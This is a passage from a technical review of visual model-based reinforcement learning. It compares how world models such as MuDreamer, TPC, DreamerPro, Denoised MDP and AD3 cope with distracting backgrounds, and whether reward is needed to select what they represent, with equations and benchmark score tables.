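TD-MPC2 adapts this idea to continuous actions. It also predicts rewards and values without a decoder, but it adds self-prediction by training the dynamics network to match the encoder's next latent state. Zhu and colleagues tested TD-MPC2's predecessor, TD-MPC, and found that it performed worse with video backgrounds. They attribute this to latent states that contain more information than they need, which value equivalence allows.

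Training on rewards and values alone can also be slow. With about two hours of play per Atari game and no added distractors, MuZero reached 56 percent of the mean human score. EfficientZero, a later version that adds self-prediction and other changes, reached 190 percent. The scores are consistent with self-prediction helping to build the model's representation, but the other changes may account for some of the gain.

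*MuDreamer* brings value prediction into DreamerV3. Its world model predicts rewards, whether the episode continues, values and actions. For the value target, it uses a return computed backwards along each stored sequence. Leaving out the end of episodes, this is

$$R_t = r_{t+1} + \gamma\big[(1-\lambda)\,v(s_{t+1}) + \lambda R_{t+1}\big]$$

With λ at 0.95, the target relies mostly on rewards the agent later received and partly on the value estimate *v*. A bent leg that leads to a good stride ten steps later therefore affects the current target, unlike in Dreamer's reward loss. The stored sequences come from older policies, so the model learns values that are somewhat out of date.

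MuDreamer's action predictor takes the previous latent state and the current image's features as input. It can't use the current latent state because that was computed from the action it has to predict. On some tasks, the encoder's features collapsed to the same values for every image. Batch normalisation, which rescales each feature to a fixed spread across a batch of examples, prevented this.

MuDreamer averaged 517.0 with driving videos, but its results, from three seeds per task, varied widely between tasks. It scored 905 in Cup Catch, where DreamerV3 scored 28, and 914 in Reacher Easy, where DreamerV3 scored 154. But it scored 0.2 in Hopper Hop, 0.0 in Cartpole Swingup Sparse and 13.5 in Reacher Hard. With plain backgrounds, it scored 312, 582 and 733 on those three tasks, so it could learn them when nothing competed for its capacity. The paper describes Hopper Hop and Cartpole Swingup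 Sparse as sparse-reward tasks. Sparse reward alone doesn't explain the failures, since MuDreamer scored 899 in Cartpole Balance Sparse, where the pole starts almost upright and reward is easy to find.

In ablations on the 20 tasks with plain backgrounds, the full agent averaged 785, compared with 629 without value prediction, 648 without action prediction and 505 without either. Predicting only rewards and the next latent state was therefore enough to build a moderately useful model in clean scenes, and predicting actions added about as much as predicting values. The paper doesn't repeat these ablations with videos, so it's unclear which signal removed the traffic.

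### Whether reward builds or selects

The methods rely on reward to very different degrees. In the table, "builds" means the method depends on reward or value to learn the representation in the first place.

| Method | How reward enters | Other signals that train the representation | Role of reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| DBC | Distances between states, value gradient | Self-prediction | Builds and selects |
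| TIA | Reward loss, reversed for the distractor model | Image reconstruction | Selects |
| RePo | Reward loss | Self-prediction under an information limit | Builds and selects |
| HRSSM | Distances between states, reward loss | Masked latent prediction | Mainly selects |
| MuZero | Reward and value losses | Move probabilities from search | Builds and selects |
| TD-MPC2 | Reward and value losses | Self-prediction | Builds and selects |
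| MuDreamer | Reward and value losses | Action prediction, self-prediction | Shares both roles with action prediction |

In RePo and MuDreamer, reward helps shape the model's representation, and the results count against a strict division in which prediction alone builds the representation and reward only selects from it. Most of the successes come from control tasks that give a reward at almost every step, which provides far more information than the occasional points in many Atari games. DreamerV2's near-total failure on Atari without the image gradient is therefore compatible with RePo's success on control tasks.

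TIA and HRSSM are better suited than RePo to testing whether selection needs reward. Removing reward from RePo's representation loss would probably make the latent state collapse, so the experiment would not test selection. TIA would still learn a model from reconstruction without reward, and researchers could check whether its task model still represented the cheetah.

### Separating reward from the rest of the method

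A method can beat Dreamer for several reasons at once. It may remove a harmful image loss, add a useful signal such as action prediction, limit the information in the latent state or give reward more influence. MuDreamer does all of these except limit the information in the latent state. In its comparison on driving videos, MuDreamer averaged 517, DreamerPro 445, TPC 373 and DreamerV3 84. DreamerPro and TPC are versions of Dreamer without image reconstruction, and neither uses MuDreamer's value and action predictors. DreamerPro therefore achieved more than four fifths of MuDreamer's improvement over DreamerV3 without either predictor.

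Changing the weight on reward made little difference in *MuDreamer*. For a comparison on six of the tasks with videos, the paper multiplied the reward loss by 100, following DreamerPro. MuDreamer then averaged 661, compared with 668 on the same tasks with the normal weight. This shows only that the weight on immediate reward, within this range, didn't limit the agent. Reward may still have mattered, because value prediction also passes on information about reward, and its weight stayed the same.

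Freed and colleagues come closer to isolating a single change. Their method, called VIBES, replaces reconstruction with the following objective, which training maximises:

$$\mathbb{E}\sum_t \Big[ \ln \hat{p}(s_t \mid s_{t-1}, a_{t-1}) - \ln \hat{p}_{\psi}(s_t \mid \text{full history}) + \ln \hat{p}(r_t \mid s_t, a_t) \Big]$$

The first term trains the dynamics network to predict the next latent state. The second uses an adversary, a network that predicts the same latent state from all earlier images and actions. If the adversary predicts better than the dynamics network, the previous latent state must have lost useful information, and training changes the encoder to reduce the difference. The last term is the reward loss.

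Freed and colleagues prove that, under ideal conditions, the best solutions group histories according to a bisimulation relation. But an encoder that keeps every detail of the past also satisfies the objective. The pressure to discard the video comes from a separate limit on capacity, which the theorems don't cover. The latent state has a fixed length and contains a fixed amount of noise.

They compared three versions of this agent on the Distracting Control Suite, using background videos absent from training and five seeds per task.

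| Training losses | Mean over six tasks | Ball in Cup Catch | Reacher Easy | Cheetah Run | Walker Walk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward, latent prediction, adversary | 701 | 844 | 930 | 489 | 574 |
| Reward, latent prediction | 606 | 593 | 925 | 436 | 556 |
| Reward, latent prediction, image reconstruction | 417 | 144 | 360 | 469 | 639 |

The bottom two versions differ in the image loss, and adding it lowered the mean score from 606 to 417. Every version trains on reward, so this drop measures the harm from reconstruction, and none of the differences in the table measures the benefit of reward. However, scores in Cheetah Run and Walker Walk were slightly higher with reconstruction, and Freed and colleagues leave open when it remains competitive.

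The Reacher Easy results are indirect evidence about reward. Without the image loss, both versions scored above 920, while no earlier method in the comparison passed 600. Freed and colleagues suggest that many methods concentrate on what the agent's actions can change and so lose the target. Their reward loss requires the latent state to include the target. This is consistent with the StarWM experiment, in which reward prediction kept a filter trained on actions from losing the target. But the version with image reconstruction had the same reward loss and scored only 360, so the reward loss alone was not enough to preserve the target when it competed with the video.

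On Realistic ManiSkill, a large enough reconstruction model did well without any of these changes. Each room stays still during an episode, and the agent sees 88 different rooms during training. DreamerV3 with 10.5 million parameters scored 607 for lifting the cube and 851 for turning the tap, over six seeds. VIBES, with 3.3 million parameters, scored 562 and 757, and neither difference was statistically significant. A DreamerV3 with only 0.7 million parameters scored 435 and 105. The larger DreamerV3 still grouped its latent states by room, so it succeeded while representing the background. Without a plain-background comparison, we can't tell how much of the larger model's advantage came from having enough capacity to represent the background. But the results suggest that, when backgrounds are still, more capacity can make up for not selecting what to represent.

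In all of these experiments, each agent collects its own training data, so differences in that data could still affect what the models learn even if the losses were perfectly matched. Training both versions on the same recorded experience would rule this out.

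## Intervention experiments: filtering distraction without reward

Methods that give reward more influence over the latent state usually beat Dreamer when a video plays in the background. This supports using reward to select what the model represents only if other ways of selecting do worse. Some agents filter the background by how predictable it is or by whether their actions affect it, and others rely on a person to point out what matters. Several of these agents match or beat the reward-based methods. But most still train the world model to predict reward, so a good score doesn't show that the filter alone was responsible.

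### Temporal predictability

A world model can drop random static without using reward if it keeps only what the past helps it predict. Nguyen, Shu and colleagues (2021), in *Temporal Predictive Coding For Model-Based Planning In Latent Space*, built an agent called TPC on this principle. It has no decoder. For a batch of *K* recorded sequences, training maximises

$$\ell = \mathbb{E}\,\frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K} \ln \frac{F\big(s_t^{(i)} \mid s_{<t}^{(i)}, a_{<t}^{(i)}\big)}{\frac{1}{K}\sum_{j=1}^{K} F\big(s_t^{(i)} \mid s_{<t}^{(j)}, a_{<t}^{(j)}\big)}$$

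*F* is the probability that the dynamics network gives to a latent state after a particular history of states and actions. The score is high when each state is much more likely after its own history than after the histories of other sequences. It is at most ln *K*, and at most 0 if every image has the same latent state. As in forward modelling, storing static brings no benefit.

TPC also trains on self-prediction, on a second contrastive term that prevents collapse by keeping the states of different images apart, and on a reward loss. Nguyen and colleagues prove that if the encoder captures all the predictable information and its latent states also predict reward perfectly, nothing else in the images could improve the policy. They don't prove that everything the encoder captures is useful to the policy. A predictable car can raise the score as much as a predictable leg, so TPC may keep both.

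Nguyen and colleagues drew a new background at random for every frame, so only the agent's body was predictable. TPC learned the task but Dreamer did not. Decoders trained afterwards could reconstruct the body but not the background from TPC's latent states. They could reconstruct most of the image from Dreamer's latent states, but not the body. TPC still learned the task when its reward predictor was trained separately, so the representation needed no reward gradient with this kind of background.

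Driving videos were different because they are partly predictable. Nguyen and colleagues raised the weight on the reward loss from 1 to 100 or 1,000, depending on the task, and describe joint reward learning as crucial here. They made the same change to Dreamer, which still failed on all six tasks. After 1 million steps, TPC clearly led on two tasks and roughly tied with another contrastive agent on two more. Every agent failed on the other two, Hopper Hop and Cup Catch, though TPC learned Cup Catch by 2 million steps. DBC, which uses reward to select what to represent, failed on all six. Nguyen and colleagues note that DBC's original tests used a single video for both training and testing.

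They offer two explanations for TPC's success with videos. Much of the detail in a video may really be unpredictable, or it may be predictable in principle but too hard for the network to predict.

*DreamerPro* (Deng, Jang and Ahn, 2021) replaces the image target with a cluster label. Its agent learns 2,500 prototypes, each a vector of 32 numbers. It makes two slightly shifted copies of each image, and a slowly changing copy of the encoder compares them with the prototypes. An algorithm then spreads the batch evenly over the prototypes so that the images can't all collapse onto one. The world model learns to predict each image's assignment, both from the other shifted copy and from its latent state, which also contains information about earlier images and actions. In ablations, the agent did well only with both predictions.

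Neither prediction is specific to the agent's body, since prototypes could group images by traffic as well as by pose. Deng and colleagues expect the benefit to arise because a model freed from pixel detail has more capacity for the task. They compared three agents on driving videos not used in training, with three runs per task.

| Task | Dreamer | TPC | DreamerPro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cartpole Swingup | 126 | 521 | 671 |
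| Cheetah Run | 30 | 444 | 349 |
| Cup Catch | 88 | 477 | 493 |
| Finger Spin | 10 | 655 | 826 |
| Reacher Easy | 82 | 462 | 641 |
| Walker Run | 35 | 161 | 394 |
| Mean | 62 | 453 | 562 |

All three agents used a reward loss weight of 1,000. The agent with reconstruction therefore did poorly even with a strong reward loss, and removing reconstruction made a very large difference. But the table doesn't show how well TPC or DreamerPro would filter the videos with an ordinary reward loss.

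Deng and colleagues' results on Cartpole Swingup Sparse, where the agent earns reward only when the pole is upright, suggest that frequent reward was helping in the video tests. With plain backgrounds, all three agents scored between 770 and 820. In preliminary tests with videos, all three scored close to zero, so the researchers switched to the version with frequent rewards. The 2022 conference version of *DreamerPro* claims better overall performance than contrastive agents under distraction, and performance similar to Dreamer's on standard tasks.

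### What the agent can control

InfoPower, the method of Bharadhwaj, Babaeizadeh and colleagues (2022), in *INFOrmation Prioritization through EmPOWERment in Visual Model-Based RL*, favours content that reveals the agent's actions. It measures this with a quantity called empowerment:

$$I(A_{t-1}; Z_t \mid Z_{t-1}) = H(A_{t-1} \mid Z_{t-1}) - H(A_{t-1} \mid Z_t, Z_{t-1})$$

*A* is the action, *Z* is the latent state and *H* is entropy, or uncertainty. If the agent picks one of eight actions at random, its choice has an entropy of 3 bits. If the latent states before and after the action identify the action exactly, the second term is 0 and empowerment is 3 bits. If the latent states contain only traffic, the second term is also 3 bits and empowerment is 0.

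A contrastive loss trains InfoPower's encoder to keep information about the image, whether relevant or not. Training must also keep a second quantity above a fixed threshold. This quantity is empowerment plus information about reward, minus a penalty for latent states that are hard to predict. Reward prediction is therefore part of the filter, and it can preserve information about things that the agent can't control but that affect its reward.

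When Bharadhwaj and colleagues enlarged the background video window in Walker Stand from 32 by 32 pixels to the full 64 by 64, Dreamer's score after 1 million steps fell from 240 to 157 and DBC's from 390 to 221. InfoPower's fell only from 650 to 624. A contrastive version of Dreamer without empowerment fell from 590 to 485. Much of InfoPower's lead over Dreamer therefore came from dropping reconstruction.

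They also compared InfoPower with the published scores of TIA, which uses reward to divide the image between two models. On seven tasks with grayscale driving videos, InfoPower averaged 559 after 800,000 steps and TIA averaged 483. Most of the difference came from Finger Spin and Cup Catch. On the other five tasks, the methods were within 34 points of each other. Favouring controllable content worked about as well as sorting by reward, although InfoPower also used reward.

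InfoPower's policy also earns a bonus for empowerment, which encourages exploration. Removing the bonus lowered scores, mainly in the first 200,000 steps and on tasks with sparse rewards. Some of the method's advantage may therefore come from better data. The ablations never removed empowerment from the representation loss, so they don't measure how much it helped there.

TaskSense, Islam and Huber's method, divides the image into an 8-by-8 grid. A small network uses the previous latent state to set the probability of attending to each cell, and during training the mask varies randomly around those probabilities. The encoder receives the masked image and the mask, and the decoder reconstructs only the masked image.

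A penalty on the average mask value encourages the network to hide as much as possible. On its own, this penalty would favour a blank mask, so a second small network has to predict the agent's action from the change in the encoder's output between successive images. In Cheetah Run, the resulting mask kept the legs and hid the torso and the background.

With random background frames, TaskSense averaged 490 over six tasks, compared with 397 for DreamerV3. The improvement came mostly from Cheetah Run, Walker Walk and Walker Run. TaskSense still scored only 140 in Cartpole Swingup and 2 in Hopper Hop. Filtering also lowered the average score in clean scenes, to 708 compared with 777 for DreamerV3.

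Either removing action prediction or making the mask deterministic substantially reduced scores on the two tasks where Islam and Huber tested these changes. They attribute the drop with a deterministic mask to losing the variety of partial images that a random mask provides, so not all of the improvement comes from selecting the right regions. The rest of the agent trains like DreamerV3, and they acknowledge that the reinforcement learning objective also gives the mask an indirect signal.

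*CF-JEPA* is a joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), a type of model that learns by self-prediction, and it trains without reward. Its latent state has a controllable part of 128 numbers and an uncontrollable part of 64. One network predicts the controllable part using the action, and another predicts the uncontrollable part without it. An inverse-dynamics loss trains the controllable part so that the action can be inferred from it, and a reversed version removes information about the action from the uncontrollable part. A third loss spreads out the latent states to prevent collapse. The planner uses only the controllable part.

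The paper compares this model with two other JEPAs. LeWM uses self-prediction and the spreading loss, while SMWM replaces the spreading loss with inverse dynamics over its whole latent state. All three learned from recordings with coloured rectangles moving along the edges of the image. The table gives the proportion of trials in which the agent reached its goal.

| Task | Rectangles | LeWM | SMWM | CF-JEPA |
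|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 2 | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.48 |
| PushT | 2 | 0.01 | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| PushT | 64 | not tested | 0.27 | 0.57 |
| TwoRoom | 2 | 0.33 | 0.98 | 0.95 |
| TwoRoom | 32 | not tested | 0.46 | 0.82 |

With only a few rectangles, predicting actions was often enough. Dividing the latent state helped in Reacher, where the arm is thin, and when there were many rectangles. On a fourth task, moving a cube, SMWM and CF-JEPA did equally well, but success there stayed the same even when the camera pointed away, so it didn't depend on seeing the robot.

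The division reduces performance in clean scenes. Without rectangles, CF-JEPA succeeded in 61 percent of Reacher trials and 78 percent of PushT trials, compared with 86 and 96 percent for LeWM. The paper suggests that PushT has no uncontrollable content, so the spreading loss pushes useful information into the part the planner ignores. This would also explain why CF-JEPA did better in PushT with two rectangles than with none.

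These results are the clearest evidence here against the reward-selector claim, because the model filtered out the rectangles without a reward loss. Some information about the task still entered training, since the researchers set the weight on action prediction separately for each task and the Reacher recordings came from an agent trained by reinforcement learning. But the rectangles appeared in the training images regardless of how well the recorded agent performed, so the choice of recordings can't explain why the model filtered them out.

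### A person's knowledge of the task

Sometimes a person can specify which objects matter. *Make the Pertinent Salient* (Kim, Lanier and colleagues, 2024) introduces Segmentation Dreamer, which is built on DreamerV3. Its encoder receives the full image, but its decoder reconstructs only the task objects against a blank background. The mask identifying those objects comes either from the simulator or from a segmentation model adapted with one to ten labelled images. Once trained, the agent doesn't need a mask.

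Segmentation models make mistakes. If one misses the cheetah's leg, the target image shows an empty space there, and the reconstruction loss trains the world model not to represent the leg. A second decoder therefore learns to predict the mask from the latent state. Training ignores the reconstruction error at any pixel that this decoder marks as relevant but the segmentation model doesn't. With one labelled image, this correction raised the mean score over six tasks from 563 to 674.

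The second decoder's errors don't train the rest of the world model. When Kim and colleagues let them do so, the mean fell to 366. The predicted masks were useful for choosing what to reconstruct, but they were coarse and lacked details that matter for predicting movement, so the model learned poorly from them directly.

This experiment closely matches the test needed for the selection claim. With driving videos in the background, ordinary DreamerV3 failed on all six control tasks. On most of them, Segmentation Dreamer with simulator masks scored about as well as DreamerV3 did with plain backgrounds. Both agents received the same images and were trained to predict reward. The main difference was which pixels the decoder had to reproduce.

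The result does not support the idea that reward selects what the world model represents, because people chose the task objects before the model had learned from any reward. The sparse-reward tests strengthen this point. In Cartpole Swingup Sparse with distracting videos, Segmentation Dreamer averaged 521 over four runs using one labelled image, while DreamerPro, RePo, TIA and TD-MPC2 all failed to solve the task.

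Kim and colleagues found a similar pattern in Meta-World, a set of robot-arm tasks, when they gave a reward of 1 at steps where the task was complete and 0 otherwise. Segmentation Dreamer learned faster and performed better than the other methods. RePo, the strongest of those methods with ordinary rewards, did poorly with these sparse ones. Rare rewards provide little of the information about what is relevant that a mask provides from the start.

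The mask still contains information about the task. If the cheetah had to match the speed of a passing car, someone would have to add the car to the mask. People can also leave something important out of the mask. In Cheetah Run, Kim and colleagues at first included only the cheetah's body, and the agent did worse than DreamerV3 with a plain background. Adding the ground, which the feet push against, closed much of the gap.

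On the control tasks, DreamerPro outperformed the other three earlier methods, RePo, TIA and TD-MPC2, which all depend more directly on reward to determine what they represent. This counts against the idea that reward-based selection is generally better, although DreamerPro also has a heavily weighted reward loss.

### Bisimulation without the reward term

Toso, Shadunts and colleagues (2026), in *JEPA-Bisim*, kept the idea of a bisimulation metric but removed reward from it. Their model starts with a frozen image network, usually DINOv2, which had already learned general visual features from a large collection of images. DINOv2 describes each of 196 image patches with 384 numbers, and a new encoder reduces these to 32. For two observations with latent states *w* and *w′*, the bisimulation loss is

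$$\mathcal{L} = \Big( \lVert w - w' \rVert_2 - \gamma\, \lVert T(w,a) - T(w',a') \rVert_2 \Big)^2$$

*T* predicts the next latent state. The distance between two states should therefore match the discounted distance between the states that follow them. DBC's loss adds the difference between the two rewards to this target.

Without that difference, the loss is zero if every image has the same latent state, as with an ordinary bisimulation metric when all rewards are zero. To prevent this collapse, a regulariser requires the latent states to vary.

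Much of the filtering also depends on the regulariser. Toso and colleagues observed that DINOv2's features vary most along a direction that mainly reflects the background. After 50 epochs of training, they stopped requiring the new latent states to vary along their leading direction, but still required variation along the others. Before this change, images of the same state with different backgrounds still had latent states that were far apart. Forty epochs later, those latent states were closer together.

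Four things therefore replace reward. Similarity between predicted next states determines the distances, and the pretrained network supplies features that describe the scene well. The researchers identify the background using an assumption about the leading direction. At test time, an image of the goal specifies the task.

Toso and colleagues trained the model on a maze task with a plain background and changed the colours only at test time. The model succeeded in 78 percent of 50 trials with the original background and, on average, slightly more often with altered backgrounds. DINO-WM, which plans directly with DINOv2 features, started at 80 percent and lost about a fifth of its successes on average. When Toso and colleagues trained the image network from scratch, their method lost 29 percent, so the pretrained features were important.

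On PushT with only 1,000 training samples, the new model lost 8 percent of its successes on average, while DINO-WM lost 48 percent. However, the new model started from a lower success rate, 36 percent compared with DINO-WM's 48 percent.

These experiments test whether a model can cope with a new background, which is a different problem from learning while a video competes for the model's capacity. The evidence that reward was unnecessary is also indirect. Toso and colleagues found that a reward predictor's error quickly fell to almost zero in the maze task, and concluded that reward added little. Comparing the model with an otherwise identical one trained on reward would have been a stronger test.

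They also prove that if two images are a distance *d* apart under the reward-free metric, their planning costs over *T* steps differ by at most 8*HTd*, where *H* limits the size of the latent states. When a metric includes reward, the bound levels off as *T* grows, but this one keeps increasing. It also doesn't rule out collapse, where all images have the same latent state. Their planning costs would then be equal, and the planner would have no way to choose between actions.

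### What the filters assume

Each filter depends on an assumption about the distractors, and the test backgrounds often satisfy it.

| Method | Assumption about distractors | Backgrounds in the tests | Reward loss in the world model |
|---|---|---|---|
| TPC | Hard to predict from the past | Random frames, driving videos, simple motion | Yes, with a high weight for videos |
| DreamerPro | Of little use for telling clusters apart | Driving videos | Yes, with a high weight |
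| InfoPower | Unaffected by actions | Videos, some showing a similar robot | Yes |
| TaskSense | Unaffected by actions | Random frames | Yes |
| CF-JEPA | Unaffected by actions | Rectangles at the image's edges | No |
| Segmentation Dreamer | Distinguishable from objects chosen in advance | Driving videos | Yes |
| JEPA-Bisim | Confined mainly to one direction of variation | New colours, moving dots | No |

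The rectangles in the *CF-JEPA* tests move at constant speeds, never respond to the agent and never cover the task. Islam and Huber's random background frames did not help predict actions. The hardest videos in Bharadhwaj and colleagues' main tests show a robot like the one the agent controls, but they still satisfy InfoPower's assumption because the recorded robot does not respond to the agent's actions. The results show that the filters work under these conditions, but a real scene may not meet them. A person working beside a robot may react to it, and DreamerPro fails when the background depends on the agent's actions.

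Relying on human knowledge also has limits. Kim and colleagues note that objects that look like the relevant ones can confuse the segmentation model, and that nobody can list every obstacle a self-driving car might meet.

Nguyen and colleagues also tested a background with simple, easily predictable motion, which breaks TPC's assumption. TPC still did much better than Dreamer, but they attribute its focus on the agent partly to the heavier weight on the reward loss. They relied on reward to separate the agent from the background because predictability no longer did.

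## Discriminating experiments: distractors that are predictable, controllable or resemble the agent

When a driving video plays behind a simulated cheetah, a filter that keeps what the agent controls and one that keeps what predicts reward should both keep the cheetah and drop the video. Good scores on this test therefore provide little evidence about which signal a world model needs.

Tests are more informative when the signals a filter could use to identify distractors disagree. A filter based on control should keep a background that changes with the agent's actions, and one based on predictability should keep a background that is perfectly predictable. Reward can also mislead a filter when something the agent can't influence raises or lowers its score. If a background figure looks like the agent, the model can't use appearance to tell them apart.

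### Sorting by control and reward

Wang, Du and colleagues, who proposed the two-by-two table of controllable and reward-relevant information, built a world model around it called a Denoised MDP. It splits the latent state into three parts, *x*, *y* and *z*, with different dynamics:

$$x' \sim p(x' \mid x, a), \qquad y' \sim p(y' \mid y), \qquad z' \sim p(z' \mid x', y', z, a), \qquad r = r_x(x) + r_y(y)$$

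Only *x* and *z* respond to actions, and only *x* and *y* affect the reward. In the curtain example, *x* would contain the curtain, *y* the weather and the plane, and *z* the bird. The policy uses only *x*.

This structure doesn't force anything out of *x*, which could hold the whole scene. The training loss therefore makes information more expensive to store there:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{recon}} + \alpha\big(\mathrm{KL}_x + \beta\,\mathrm{KL}_y + \beta\,\mathrm{KL}_z\big), \qquad 0 < \beta \le 1$$

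The first term covers errors in both the image and the reward. The KL terms influence whether content is stored in *x* or *y*. If β is 1/8, a detail of the video that adds 2 bits to either KL term raises the loss by 2 in *x* but only 0.25 in *y*, so it should move to *y*. A limb is much harder to predict in *y*, whose dynamics receive no actions. If it adds 0.1 bits in *x* and 2 bits in *y*, it raises the loss by 0.1 in *x* and 0.25 in *y*, so it stays in *x*. A small enough β would move the limb to *y* as well. Wang, Du and colleagues found that larger values of β often worked better in clean scenes and that smaller ones sometimes helped in noisy scenes.

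The main experiments used a simpler version without *z*, which trained faster and sometimes scored higher. This version drops only what the agent can't control, so it would keep the bird. The reward loss uses both *x* and *y*, so it doesn't generally favor *x*. It can still affect how information is divided between them when the reward isn't a simple sum of their contributions. In Reacher, the reward depends on the distance between the arm and the target, so predicting it accurately requires both in the same part.

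The researchers compared this version with Dreamer and TIA, which uses reward to divide the image between two models. All three had about 7.5 million parameters. The table gives the mean score over Cheetah Run, Walker Walk and Reacher Easy, with the standard deviation, from five runs.

| Background | Denoised MDP | Dreamer | TIA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 801 ± 97 | 849 ± 137 | 770 ± 97 |
| Video | 598 ± 118 | 228 ± 103 | 407 ± 225 |
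| Video that also disturbs the reward | 563 ± 143 | 212 ± 90 | 261 ± 200 |
| Video with a shaking camera | 254 ± 114 | 99 ± 28 | 152 ± 161 |

In the third row, the brightness of a patch of video shifts a sensor reading used to calculate the reward, such as the cheetah's speed. The agent should ignore the brightness because it can't change it, but a model that sorts information by reward may keep it. TIA's mean score was 146 points lower than with ordinary video, and the Denoised MDP's was 35 points lower. The size of TIA's drop is uncertain because its scores varied widely, but its reconstructions also showed poor separation.

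A shaking camera moves the body and the background together, so TIA can't remove the motion by masking pixels. The Denoised MDP did better than TIA here, but CURL, a model-free agent that trains on randomly cropped images, averaged 390. Random cropping builds in the assumption that small image shifts don't matter.

Sorting is harder in RoboDesk, where a robot arm works at a desk in front of a large television playing colour videos. Pressing a green button turns on a small light and tints the television picture green. The agent earns reward for approaching the button, pressing it and making the picture greener. It controls the tint but not the video, although a green meadow in the video would also raise the reward. The tint and the video occupy the same pixels, so no mask can separate them.

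Decoded images showed that Dreamer kept everything and that TIA's distractor model captured none of the noise. The Denoised MDP kept the arm, the button, the light and the tint in *x*, and moved the video, the flickering room lights and the camera shake to *y*. It generally earned more reward than the other methods. The desk also had blocks that the arm could move without affecting the reward, but the version without *z* has no mechanism for dropping them. These experiments therefore support selecting information by whether the agent can control it, but they don't test what happens when the agent can control something irrelevant to the reward.

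### A second body that looks like the agent

When the distractor is a driving video, appearance alone may be enough to distinguish the agent's body from the background. *AD3* (Wang, Wan and colleagues, 2024) removed this clue by placing a second body of the same kind behind the agent. The second body replays movements recorded during earlier training on the same task, so it never responds to the agent.

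A Denoised MDP should in principle move the second body to *y*, but it averaged 303 over four tasks with four seeds each, compared with 353 for plain Dreamer and 285 for TIA. Dreamer beat TIA on every task and the Denoised MDP on three, although many of these differences were smaller than the variation between runs. DBC, which trains its encoder to match a reward-based distance, averaged 41.

Dreamer averaged only 137 on the same tasks with driving videos. A second cheetah covers much less of the image than a video, so it should take up less of the model's capacity. Wang, Wan and colleagues suggest that Dreamer does relatively well because it keeps both bodies, including the agent's. A method that removes content can remove the agent instead of the distractor. TIA is particularly at risk because it trains its distractor model to reconstruct the whole image, on the assumption that distractors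 make up most of it. When the two bodies are the same size, the distractor model can end up representing the agent.

AD3 instead infers an "implicit action" for the distractor. Two networks, *G* and *F*, learn together:

$$\hat{a}^-_t = G(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1}), \qquad \hat{s}_{t+1} = F(s_t, a_t, \hat{a}^-_t)$$

*G* takes two successive states and the agent's known action, and outputs a short code. *F* then predicts the second state from the first state, the agent's action and the code. Suppose the agent's cheetah pushes off with its rear leg while the recorded one lands. The agent's action already helps *F* predict the push, so the code is most useful if it describes the landing.

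The code has to be small, or *G* could copy the next state into it. For lookalikes, it has four variables with four possible values each, or 8 bits. For driving videos, it has 8 to 12 variables, each with as many possible values as there are variables, or up to 43 bits.

AD3 then trains two Dreamer-style models that reconstruct the image together. The task model receives the agent's action, and the distractor model receives the implicit action. Each body is easiest to predict from its own action, so the KL terms favour representing it in the model that receives that action. AD3 predicts reward from the task model, as TIA does, but drops TIA's reversed reward loss and extra full-image decoder. It averaged 426 with lookalikes and 379 with driving videos, the highest of the five methods in both cases.

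To test what did the sorting, Wang, Wan and colleagues changed the action that the distractor model received and kept the losses the same. They ran four versions on Cheetah Run and Walker Run with lookalikes:

- With the second body's true actions, the models separated the two bodies almost perfectly and the agent scored well.
- With implicit actions, the separation was similar, and the agent scored even higher on Cheetah Run.
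- With the agent's own actions, the bodies swapped places, so the task model contained little about the agent.
- With no actions, the task model kept both bodies.

The reward loss trained only the task model in every version, yet it didn't prevent the swap. Information about actions therefore determined which body the task model represented, at least in these two tasks.

AD3 needs a record of the agent's real actions. Nikulin, Zisman and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Action Learning Requires Supervision in the Presence of Distractors*, studied models that have to infer the agent's actions from video alone. Without real actions, a small code can make matters worse, because it may describe the background if that explains the change between frames more easily than the agent does. Adding the true actions for as little as 2.5 percent of the data during training improved later performance 4.2 times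 on average. These agents learned by imitation, so the missing information came from actions, not reward. *Segment to Focus* (2026) tries to do without even those labels.

### Where information about actions stops helping

Subtraction is another way to use actions. Li, Fei and colleagues (2026), in *Dueling World Models*, predict the change in the latent state *z* for many candidate actions and subtract the average:

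$$u(z, a) = \Delta(z, a) - \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \Delta(z, a_k)$$

Suppose going left changes the agent's position by −1 and going right changes it by +1, while a lookalike moves by +3 whichever action the agent takes. The average change across the two actions is 0 for the agent and +3 for the lookalike. Subtracting these averages leaves the agent's −1 and +1 unchanged and reduces the lookalike's movement to 0. The method needs no reward, and it removes the lookalike's movement exactly, whatever that movement is, provided the model predicts the same movement for every action.

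Now suppose the background brightens by 4 units when the agent goes right and stays the same when it goes left. Subtracting the average change of 2 leaves +2 for right and −2 for left, so the background looks as controllable as the agent. Li and colleagues built cases in which the distractor's motion follows the action and found that their method failed to reject it.

Hutson and colleagues built a benchmark called Reafferent Control around this problem. Reafference is the biological term for sensations caused by an animal's own movement, such as the sight of its shadow. The benchmark has 2,500 backgrounds, each a 16-by-16 grid of randomly coloured squares. Which grid appears depends on the elapsed time, divided into 625 possible values, and the first number in the agent's last action, divided into 4 possible values.

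The grids are useless for controlling the cheetah, but they are completely predictable and depend on the agent. Inverse dynamics training encourages the model to represent them because each grid reveals part of the last action. An exact bisimulation metric would ignore them, since they affect neither the reward nor the cheetah's later states, but the experiments didn't include a bisimulation method.

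Once the dynamics network has learned the pattern, it can also predict the next grid, so storing that grid in the latent state adds almost nothing to DreamerV3's KL penalty. If the grids appeared in random order, identifying each one would take about 11.3 bits. Hutson and colleagues tested random order and found that DreamerV3 learned the task despite the changing background, so visual clutter alone doesn't explain the failure. The model can learn the regular sequence, and doing so uses capacity in the network's weights because the grids contain 640,000 coloured squares in total.

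The table shows scores in Cheetah Run, with standard deviations over three seeds. PSP is policy-shaped prediction, the method that Hutson and colleagues propose.

| Agent | Plain background | Driving video | Action-linked grids |
|---|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3 | 521 ± 136 | 244 ± 81 | 158 ± 46 |
| DreamerPro | 908 ± 2 | 179 ± 24 | 40 ± 9 |
| TIA | 774 ± 23 | 549 ± 239 | 200 ± 204 |
| Denoised MDP | 763 ± 63 | 397 ± 112 | 7 ± 4 |
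| PSP | 712 ± 32 | 409 ± 125 | 383 ± 24 |
| DrQ-v2 (model-free) | 736 ± 17 | 364 ± 61 | 565 ± 36 |

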